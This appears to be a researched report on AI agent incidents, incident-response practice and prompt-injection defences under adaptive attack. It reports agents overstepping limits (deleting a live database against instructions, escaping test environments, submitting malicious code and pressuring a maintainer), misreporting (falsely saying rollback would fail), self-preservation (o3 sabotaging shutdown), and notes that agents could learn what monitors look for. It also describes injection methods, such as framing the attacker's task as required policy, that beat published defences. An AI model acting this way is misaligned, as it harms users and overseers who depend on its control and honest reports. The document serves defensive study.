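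It is hard to say how much of the harm involves an attacker. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, cites a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents. The analysis separated unintentional failures, such as user error and unauthorised decisions, from deliberate ones, such as backdoors and poisoned training data. It predates today's agents, so the case for procedures rests on individual examples and an argument about how agents work.

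### Harm within the agent's permissions

Anthropic gives three invented examples of agents that pursue the user's goal within their permissions and still do damage.

One harm with no attacker is a mistaken deletion. Suppose Maria asks an agent to delete all emails from last month and all emails from a certain person. She means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. If she has 260 emails from last month and 90 from this person, with 15 in both groups, she expects to lose 15 and loses 260 + 90 − 15 = 335. The agent's reading is arguably the more literal one, so training it to follow instructions more exactly wouldn't help.

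Another example is an agent that has no email access and sends a calendar invitation instead. Whoever withheld email access may have wanted to stop the agent from contacting anyone, but the software only blocked the email tool.

The last agent can't open the human resources system, but it works out what employees earn from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it has permission to read. For example, if a team of six has a salary budget of $420,000 and the offer letters for five of them add up to $350,000, the sixth person earns $70,000.

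Anthropic argues that the ability to find paths the user didn't spell out both makes agents useful and causes these harms. If that is right, better models won't necessarily have fewer such accidents. They may understand requests better, but they will also find more ways around a missing permission.

Defences aimed only at injection do little here, since there is no planted text and the request came from a trusted user. The label rules in FIDES would permit the salary calculation, because anyone who may read all the source documents may also read anything derived from them. Limits on access and ways to undo actions still help.

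### Losses and near losses

In July 2025, an investor named Jason Lemkin lost a live database this way while building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the database, along with records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin tried one and got the data back. Replit responded by separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

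Only an instruction protected Lemkin's data, and the agent didn't follow it. Separate databases would have prevented the damage. The agent's false report about the rollback is also a good reason not to rely on an agent's account of an accident.

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

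*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments that summer and hacked real organisations. It adds that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

It is less clear how much these tests matter to an ordinary employer. The security executives interviewed in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) accepted that the cases may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced cyber models, but concluded that a business can't assume its AI provider's built-in safeguards will meet its needs. These executives sell security products and services, but the Replit case supports their conclusion.

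Mallah (2026) wrote *NIST RFI Response* for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. He compares a harmful agent to a disloyal employee. The agent has legitimate access and no single step it takes breaks a rule, but it has no colleagues to notice that it is acting strangely. He adds that an agent that can navigate a complex organisation could also work out what its monitoring looks for. This worry goes much further than the worry that an agent will misread a request, because it assumes that the agent has aims of its own. Many of the procedures he recommends would help in either case.

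### Matching measures to harms

Researchers have measured how often human confirmation stops unwanted actions. Support for the other measures comes mainly from judgement, single cases or long use in ordinary computer security.

| Measure | Harm it should reduce | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before an action affects other people | Unwanted messages, purchases and disclosures | Experiments |
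| Checking statements against their sources | Decisions that rely on false statements | Judgement |
| Limits on combining private data | Disclosure by inference | Judgement |
| Rollback | Wrong deletions and edits | A clear mechanism and individual cases |
| Staged release | Failures that nobody foresaw | Judgement and simple statistics |
| Inventories and expiring permissions | Damage through forgotten access | Practice in computer security |
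| Logs and incident reporting | Slow responses and repeated accidents | Practice in computer security |

The calendar example suggests that confirmation should depend on what an action does rather than on which tool performs it. A rule requiring confirmation for any action that another person can see would cover emails as well as invitations, comments on shared documents and new files in shared folders, which a rule about sending email would miss. Yan's experiment suggests that such confirmation stops many unrequested actions but misses others.

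Before the agent deletes the emails, the harness can count them and show Maria a prompt asking whether she meant 15 or 335. She could answer without knowing anything about unions and intersections.

False statements do harm when somebody acts on them. If Maria's agent wrongly reports that an invoice is unpaid, she may pay it twice. Her employer can require her or the payment software to check the accounting record before paying. Anthropic warns that an agent can corrupt its own memory without an attacker by saving a mistaken inference or an outdated fact and treating it as settled. Attaching a source and date to each note would make it possible to check the note later. Checking every statement would use up the time the agent saved, so checks belong just before a payment, deletion or other step with serious consequences.

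The simplest protection against the salary calculation is to move the offer letters out of shared storage. If the agent needs both budgets and offer letters for different jobs, the harness can block it from opening one in a session where it has already opened the other. Banks apply a similar rule to staff who advise competing clients. It is hard to predict which individually harmless documents become sensitive together. A company with 40 kinds of document has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three, and Anthropic's example combined three kinds of source. In practice, somebody has to start from the secrets worth protecting and work out which combinations of documents would reveal them.

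For rollback, Mallah recommends classifying tools by how reversible their actions are and requiring a person to authorise any action that is irreversible or reaches outsiders. Backups also have to be stored where the agent can't access them, because an agent that can delete a database may be able to delete its backups too.

### Releasing an agent in stages

Staged release means giving a new agent to a small group first and expanding access as the developer learns from the agent's mistakes. Anthropic did this with Claude in Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser. The company started with about a thousand subscribers to its Max plan because it wanted experienced users to try the agent first. It added safeguards based on their use before opening the product to all paying users. In March 2026 it still called the product a research preview.

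A small trial is good at finding common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If the true rate of serious failures is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 sessions without a serious failure, a rate of up to about 0.3% is still plausible. If the finished product ran a million sessions a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 serious failures daily.

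Experienced users probably write clearer requests and notice mistakes sooner than the people who join later, so the failure rate could rise as access expands. Anthropic's account makes staged release look sensible, but it doesn't show how many accidents the slower schedule prevented.

A company that buys an agent can do the same. Maria's employer could start with five people and let the agent draft emails but not send them, then add permissions one at a time. If something goes wrong, staff will probably know which change caused it.

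### Inventories and logs

Suppose Maria's agent starts deleting invoices at three in the morning. Whoever is on call needs to know which agent is responsible, which credentials it holds and what else will stop working if they revoke those credentials.

Saul (2026), who runs the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers respond to security incidents, recommends that companies prepare before an incident by listing the accounts, keys and tokens their AI systems use, tracing where the systems' data comes from and goes, and recording how each system tends to fail. He also recommends preparing a decision tree that sets out what staff can isolate without stopping the business, and the consequences of doing nothing. In his experience, the teams that respond well did this work in advance and are no faster than other teams.

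An inventory soon goes out of date if permissions last forever. Mallah wants them to expire by default, so that an agent loses access to the payroll folder unless someone renews it. Otherwise, an agent that needed the folder once in January could still open it in December. Mallah also wants users to have one simple interface for stopping an agent, cancelling all its credentials and reviewing what it did.

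Logs show what happened, and Anthropic considers the harness the natural place to keep them because every action passes through it. Mallah argues that recording only the final output loses the chain of causes, so the log should include the agent's plans and each tool call. He also argues that the log should reveal tampering and be readable by users. In March 2026, he found that consumer products largely lacked such logs.

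Maria's employer could use a log from the harness to identify the 335 deleted emails and see whether the agent had misread the request or the mail software had malfunctioned. A log can't restore the emails, though. It also contains private material, so the employer has to decide who may read it and when to delete it.

Mallah describes narrow permissions and audit logs as mature ideas in computer security that companies seriously underuse with agents. They matured through decades of use with people and ordinary programs, so it is reasonable to expect much of the benefit to carry over to agents. By contrast, he says nobody has a validated method for detecting harmful coordination among several agents.

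### The October 2026 key practices

After the escapes of summer 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling what they call SI control incidents. These practices are mainly for training and evaluation. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the agencies were particularly concerned about unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

An agent's undirected actions count as a control incident only if they are significant and compromise a policy, control or security measure. The measure can be implicit, but the operator must have imposed it to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

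The word "implicit" makes the definition broad enough for Anthropic's examples. Relaying a message through the calendar probably qualifies if the operator withheld email to prevent contact with other people. Inferring salaries probably does too, if the ban on the human resources system was meant to keep them private. The deletion is more doubtful because Maria did tell the agent to delete emails. Whether deleting 320 extra ones compromised an implicit limit depends on how clearly she had set one.

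NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. An unauthorised payment or an unsafe movement by a machine could be a control incident even if no hacking is involved.

NSA (2026) refers more loosely in its press release to significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". The mistaken deletion would clearly fit that description, but so would most prompt injections, which the document itself doesn't treat as the primary cause of a control incident. A company counting its incidents should use the longer definition, or its figures will mix attacks with accidents.

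The practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit unwanted activity and shut it down |
| Recover | 7. Check the containment and improve it before the agent runs again |
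| Report | 8. Work with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Publish information |

Many of the preparations are familiar, such as least privilege and a short list of permitted network connections. Others address the behaviour of capable agents. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, so a forgotten open port is a likely route out. Developers should also discard each computing environment after one use where possible, limit communication between agents, and block ways for an agent to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

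Organisations should also define severity levels for incidents, rehearse their responses and work with independent auditors. In-Q-Tel runs an hour-long role play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system that has gone wrong. A rehearsal can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but finding such a gap does not show that rehearsals reduce harm.

Johnson reports that the guidance warns against relying solely on other AI systems to watch and restrain models under test. Yet Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because there is too much data for people to read. Mallah would put fixed software rules first and use AI monitors as a supplement, since an agent that can deceive a person might also deceive another model. He also thinks monitors of higher-risk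 agents need the authority to stop them, because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reads an alert.

Operators should be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research in which o3, a now-outdated OpenAI model, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Operators can avoid this problem by cutting off the agent's credentials and network connection from outside, provided that the agent can't reach those controls.

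Johnson adds that the guidance calls for policies on when to take a model or test offline. It also calls for executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. Involving executives makes some sense because an engineer with a deadline has a reason to restart early, although executives also have deadlines.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange that helps developers, researchers, governments and civil society learn from one another, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. A company could do one well and still neglect the other.

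### The organisations an agent harms

When an agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems, that company needs help quickly. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

The guidance partly answers this criticism. Practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties, and the preparations include a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary and directed at the organisation that runs the agent, which holds the logs and may want to protect its reputation. The victim may not know whose agent was responsible, in which case a reporting channel is of little use.

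Companies therefore need their own plans for harm caused by other people's agents. In a readiness checklist, SANS, which trains security professionals, asks whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, thinks few organisations have updated their response plans for AI incidents. That is a lawyer's impression rather than a survey finding, but existing guidance gives companies little reason to have updated them. Anthropic points out that all seven example incidents in NIST's general guide to incident response begin with "an attacker".

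NIST has started to address this gap. More than 400 people attended its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, and the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. The future work it lists includes updating the incident response guide and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. Until that work is done, it would help if Maria's employer and the agent's supplier agreed in their contract who must report an accident, how soon, and who keeps the logs.

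## Do the technical defences hold when the attacker adapts?

The more often a company's technical defences fail, the more it has to rely on contracts and rehearsals. Developers usually measure the failure rate with attacks written before the defence existed, but a real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the text until the attack works. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against the particular defence under test, have broken most defences that rely on training or filtering. Limits outside the model have done better so far, but they have faced fewer and weaker attacks.

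### How a test works

Many of the tests use AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich developed. It has four settings, each with simulated tools for the agent. Every scenario combines a legitimate user task, such as counting the appointments on 15 May, with an injection task that the attacker wants done, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger. The tester plants a request for the injection task in something the agent will read, such as a calendar entry. When the agent stops, a program checks which of the two tasks it completed.

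AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 attack scenarios. Testers report the attack success rate across the scenarios, but this rate means little without a measure of utility, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack. They often measure utility both with and without an injection present, since some defences interfere with the agent's work only when they detect something.

A weak or naturally cautious agent can also make a defence look more effective than it is. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on a sample of AgentDojo's office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a defence. In the case they examined, the agent read the planted text, ignored it and answered the user's question. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, a much better model. Any defence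 added to that agent would seem nearly perfect.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

AgentDojo's standard attack uses a single hand-written wording, which is public. A classifier can score perfectly by learning to recognise that wording, without learning anything about malicious requests in general. This can happen even if its developers didn't cheat, because published attacks resemble one another, and a defence built with some of them in mind will usually stop the rest.

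Research on image recognition faced the same problem a decade ago. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, recall that defences from leading conferences regularly fell to variants of simple, known attacks. Ma and colleagues add that a later study broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. So a developer's statement that it tested against adaptive attacks isn't enough, because the result depends on how hard the attackers tried.

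Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues want AI defences held to the same standard. They point out that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that the best possible result is that a serious attempt to break it fails.

### From 11% to 81%

An early demonstration came from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. It describes tests of an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In AgentDojo's results, this model was among the most resistant of its time, and the strongest existing attack worked only 11% of the time.

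CAISI's staff then wrote new attacks with testers from the UK AI Security Institute. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on other office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and messaging settings, which the team had not used during development, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target's work.

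The team also added injection tasks with worse consequences, including running a program from an untrusted address and sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger. The agent often carried them out. CAISI recommends reporting each injection task separately, because an average gives a harmless email the same weight as a mass theft of files.

A better set of attacks raised the measured risk more than sevenfold on the same model. That model is now obsolete, so the 81% figure is not an estimate of the risk for today's agents.

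### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. In their most useful automated methods, a language model proposed an injection, received a score for how the defended system reacted, and used the score to write better injections. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

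| Defence | What it does | Attacker's success after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injected examples | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on injected examples | 96% |
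| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

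The defences in the table can't be ranked against each other, because the team largely tested each one on the benchmark its developers had used, and because RPO and Circuit Breakers deal mainly with jailbreaks. The important comparison is between old and new attacks on the same defence. Meta-SecAlign, for example, had let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

Many of the successful injections didn't look like attacks. Some presented the attacker's task as a step that company policy required before the user's request could go ahead. Classifiers have little to detect in such text, and combining several didn't stop the attacks.

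People did better than the automated attacks. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of them, while the human participants as a group succeeded in all of them. A developer who tests only with software may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

The attackers could use as much computing power as they liked, and their software had access to a classifier's score for how likely a text was to be malicious. A criminal emailing Maria would normally see neither that score nor the agent's reply. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all and did not try to find out how few resources an attack would need. They still think classifiers are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

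Their result is stronger evidence against training on attacks prepared in advance than against training in general. They note that in image recognition, real robustness came from training in which an attacker kept optimising against the model as it learned. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which appeared nine months later, trains models in roughly that way, so the failure of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign doesn't show that GPT-Red's training would fail too.

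### Thirteen models and 464 attackers

The largest test with human attackers was a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition, and the sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that every model was successfully attacked at least once.

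In most of the 41 scenarios, the attacker had to get the agent to do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and text planted in a marketing message has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. If the attack works, the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

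Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, counting every rough draft as an attempt. But attackers broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For most models, successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

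Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single message, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for. That bound is reasonable for an average attacker but doubtful for a skilled one, because the participants ranged from beginners to experts and a small number of them produced a disproportionate share of the results.

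A model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance to attack. Models with higher scores on a science test tended to have slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more, which gives some support to people who want to build the defence into training.

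After the competition, the team ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so an attacker who can break the most resistant model can break most of the others with little extra work. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. This suggests that a company that chooses a resistant model is fairly safe from attacks developed on weaker ones. One template, in 63 slightly different versions, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

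Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool. In a rerun on Kimi K2, 35% of the attacks worked without reasoning and 30% with it.

### A cheaper automated attacker

Few criminals have the resources of Google DeepMind or several hundred volunteers. AutoDojo, which extends AgentDojo and a related benchmark, tests what a more ordinary attacker could do. Over six rounds, a commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, analyses why earlier injections succeeded or failed and writes a new one. Its only feedback is how often each injection succeeded, and it has no access to the defence.

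That was enough to get more attacks past several classifiers. On an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attack never got past PIGuard, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Success rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's classifier. The 28.0% for PIGuard is far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached, though they used different tests and had more resources and information. So PIGuard does make attacks harder, but a test with fixed attacks can't measure by how much.

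Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much of the instruction the agent must get from the content it reads. Some tasks specify the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user types in. Others specify the action but leave the agent to find a detail, such as paying the bill in a certain file. In the most open tasks, the agent must find the action itself in the content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded on 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the most open ones.

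This is a serious problem for Maria if she asks her agent to deal with whatever is in her inbox. The stranger no longer has to override her request, because she has asked the agent to look for plausible tasks in her email. A filter that looks for text resembling a command will find little. People who want the agent to save them the most time are also the most likely to make such open requests.

Systems that restrict the agent's actions didn't show this pattern. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the attack success rate stayed at or below 11% for every kind of task. This is partly because Progent and DRIFT often permit only reading when a request is vague, which blocks the attacker but can also prevent the agent from doing its job. Four of AutoDojo's six developers helped to design ROPE, so ROPE's result needs independent confirmation.

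CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in tasks completed when there was no attack. Progent lowered the completion rate by up to 7 percentage points. DRIFT, which uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, lowered it by 18 to 25 points on two of the models. PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier reduced the number of completed tasks by between a quarter and a half. An earlier test by He and colleagues found no such loss with PIGuard, so the effect of a classifier on task completion seems to depend heavily on how the test is set up.

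### Enforcement under adaptive attack

None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke puts a fixed policy between the agent and its tools. In principle, such a policy is harder to beat by rewording the attack. If a rule checks an email address against a list of approved addresses, no rewording will get an unlisted address accepted. The attacker has to find a gap in the rules or a part of the system where a model still makes the decision.

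Progent relies on a language model to write and update its policies. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on it. Their injections presented the malicious action as routine and already authorised, so that the policy-writing model would permit it. They used Qwen2.5-7B throughout and ran the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings against all the injection tasks, repeating each run three times.

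| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that wording gentle enough to reassure the policy writer was also less likely to influence the agent. If so, the low success rate reflects the weakness of the attack as much as the strength of Progent. Shi and colleagues had found similar rates, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, when they attacked Progent themselves with a stronger model.

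This evidence is encouraging but weak. The team tried one hand-written template on one small model, with no automated search, and their company builds security tools of this kind. AutoDojo's automated search against Progent is a somewhat better test. The search succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 5.1% for the best earlier adaptive attack, and AutoDojo's developers conclude that adapting helped the attacker little.

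AutoDojo's results for DRIFT are consistent with the argument about rewording. DRIFT also restricts the agent's actions, but it relies on a model's judgement while the agent runs. Adapting the attack more than doubled its success rate against DRIFT, from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL and ROPE track where data came from, and Ma and colleagues consider them immune to rewording if their policies are correct.

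Attacks that use only permitted actions still need to be tested, and Narisetty and colleagues name this as the next step. For example, the false address in Bob's meeting notes could get past Progent without breaking a rule.

### How current models score

While these teams were testing add-on defences, the models improved quickly. Developers publish many of their results in system cards, which accompany new models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, records that single attempts to attack an agent operating a computer succeeded 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview and 17.8% against Claude Opus 4.6. On ART, a benchmark built from crowdsourced attacks, the rate after 100 attempts was 4.8% for Mythos Preview and 75.6% for the most vulnerable Gemini model.

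Claude Opus 5 did better still, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a wider test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that resistance to injection in programming, computer use and browsing had improved more than anything else in its agent safety tests.

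Zero out of 129 is a good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 2.3%. Opus 5 also isn't Anthropic's newest model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for a later release, which also has a section on prompt injection in agents.

OpenAI's best published evidence is that GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in the re-created competition. In the competition's follow-up tests, Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks they had collected against two generations of Google's models. 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition.

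These numbers can't be ranked together because the attacks, the number of attempts and the definition of success all differ. But they do show that training has achieved far more than the failures of 2025 suggested it could, and that a buyer's choice of model can matter as much as their choice of added defence.

### One attempt and a hundred

For an attacker who keeps trying, the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives these chances of at least one success:

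| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Reducing the success rate from 1% to 0.1% means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That helps a lot if each attempt costs money or risks discovery, but an email costs almost nothing. An attacker who subscribes to the same agent can also practise on it privately and may then need to send Maria only the version that worked, so her employer can't count on seeing a suspicious run of failed attempts.

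Repeating an attack unchanged makes it more likely to succeed, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. When CAISI repeated the same attacks on five injection tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. It would have reached almost 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success.

The shortfall arises because some scenarios are weaker than others, so applying the formula to the average success rate overstates the result. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average rate is 1%, for which the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But the attacker almost certainly succeeds in the weak scenario and always fails in the rest, so the overall figure is about 10%.

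Mythos Preview seems to be an example. The notes on its card give two attack success rates for a single attempt on ART, 0.1% and 0.6%. If attempts were independent, the higher rate would imply about a 45% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 4.8%. Apparently, most scenarios resisted every attempt and a few accounted for most of the successes. Maria's employer would learn more from checking whether its own use of the agent resembles those few scenarios than from the average.

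Attackers can also send one message to many agents. At a success rate of 0.1%, an email to 10,000 similar agents would hijack ten of them on average. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but if all the agents run the same model with the same settings, the email could hijack none of them or a great many.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

These tests measure what attackers could do, but finding out what they actually do is much harder. Anthropic believes most attackers still prefer phishing and ransomware, and OpenAI believes most known attacks on ChatGPT fail, but both companies sell agents and benefit from reassuring their customers.

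More seriously, these companies can count only the attacks that someone noticed. The competition showed that an agent can do what the attacker wants while giving the user a normal-looking answer, which makes the most successful attacks especially unlikely to be recorded.

Security companies have the opposite incentive, because they sell protection. A company that scanned the web for planted instructions could report an alarming total without showing that any agent had obeyed them. A useful field measurement would need the harness's logs to count how many agents read an injection and how many then acted on it.

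Low reported losses are a reason not to panic about Maria's mailbox today, but they don't show that her defences would hold if attackers became interested. EchoLeak, for example, worked without any known harm to customers.

### A test that would settle the dispute

Nobody has tested a well-trained current model and a well-designed external policy against the same strong attack. A fair test would take one model with and without training against prompt injection, and run each version with and without the external policy. Only a developer could supply the version without this training, so at least one AI company would have to take part.

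Unlike in the test of FIDES, ordinary engineers should write the labels and policies before they see the attacks. The tasks should include many open-ended requests such as "deal with my inbox", because filters failed on these and strict policies may prevent the agent from carrying them out.

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attackers include people and automated systems, with full knowledge of the defence and the same budget against each of the four agents. The protocol would also let them forge the signs that a system uses to decide what to trust, look for leaks through side effects, and try to manipulate the person who approves exceptions. An attack should count as a success even if it stays within the agent's permitted actions or only falsifies what the agent tells the user.

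The testers should report the attacker's success rate in each scenario after one, ten, 100 and 1,000 attempts, along with the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes and the number of approvals it requests. To show with 95% confidence that an attack's success rate is below 0.1%, they would need to run about 3,000 independent attempts and see none succeed.

If the trained model's rate kept climbing as attempts accumulated while the rate under enforcement levelled off near zero, companies should put the limits outside the model for any action they must keep control of, and accept some unfinished tasks. If the trained model's rate levelled off just as low and the model finished more of the work, companies would have little reason to accept those unfinished tasks. If attackers regularly got what they wanted through permitted actions, neither defence would be enough for open-ended tasks,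 and companies would have to give agents narrower jobs.

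## How standards bodies describe the problem and the measures

Nobody has run such a test, so a company that deploys agents today has to choose its defences on incomplete evidence. It can consult documents from standards bodies and government agencies. These bodies describe attacks in detail but have been slower to address accidents. They differ on what they count as the risk, which measures they name and whether compliance is mandatory, though few of their documents on agents are binding.

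### What the bodies count as the risk

NIST's broadest list of risks is in its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), a July 2024 companion to its general framework for managing AI risks. The profile names twelve risks, from help with making weapons to environmental damage. It puts direct and indirect prompt injection under "information security". It also lists two risks that need no attacker, "confabulation" (a model confidently presenting false statements) and "human-AI configuration" (which includes people relying too much on a system).

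Anthropic points out that NIST's April 2024 draft listed wrongly specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under human-AI configuration, and that NIST dropped this language from the final text.

NIST describes attacks in a separate taxonomy, AI 100-2, whose latest finished edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. The taxonomy sorts these attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

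The stranger's email to Maria, for example, is an attack on a generative model that is already in use. The attacker wants private information, can write text that the agent will read, and needs to know very little about how the agent works. An attacker could also plant corrupted examples in the model's training data, which is called data poisoning. Scanning Maria's email would not prevent that.

Vassilev and colleagues wanted to give other standards a common language. This is useful because two suppliers may both tell Maria's employer that they have tested against prompt injection, when one tried rude requests from users and the other tried hidden text in web pages.

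On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. According to NIST's announcement (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and mitigations for them. It has a new index of attacks on agents, so that a contract or another standard can refer to a specific attack. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026, and the categories may still change.

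OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose lists of common website flaws programmers have used for two decades. Prompt injection is first on its 2025 list for applications built on language models, and "excessive agency" is sixth. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, as Maria's agent has before any stranger writes to it. The list therefore includes a design decision as a vulnerability, whereas NIST's taxonomy starts from an attacker.

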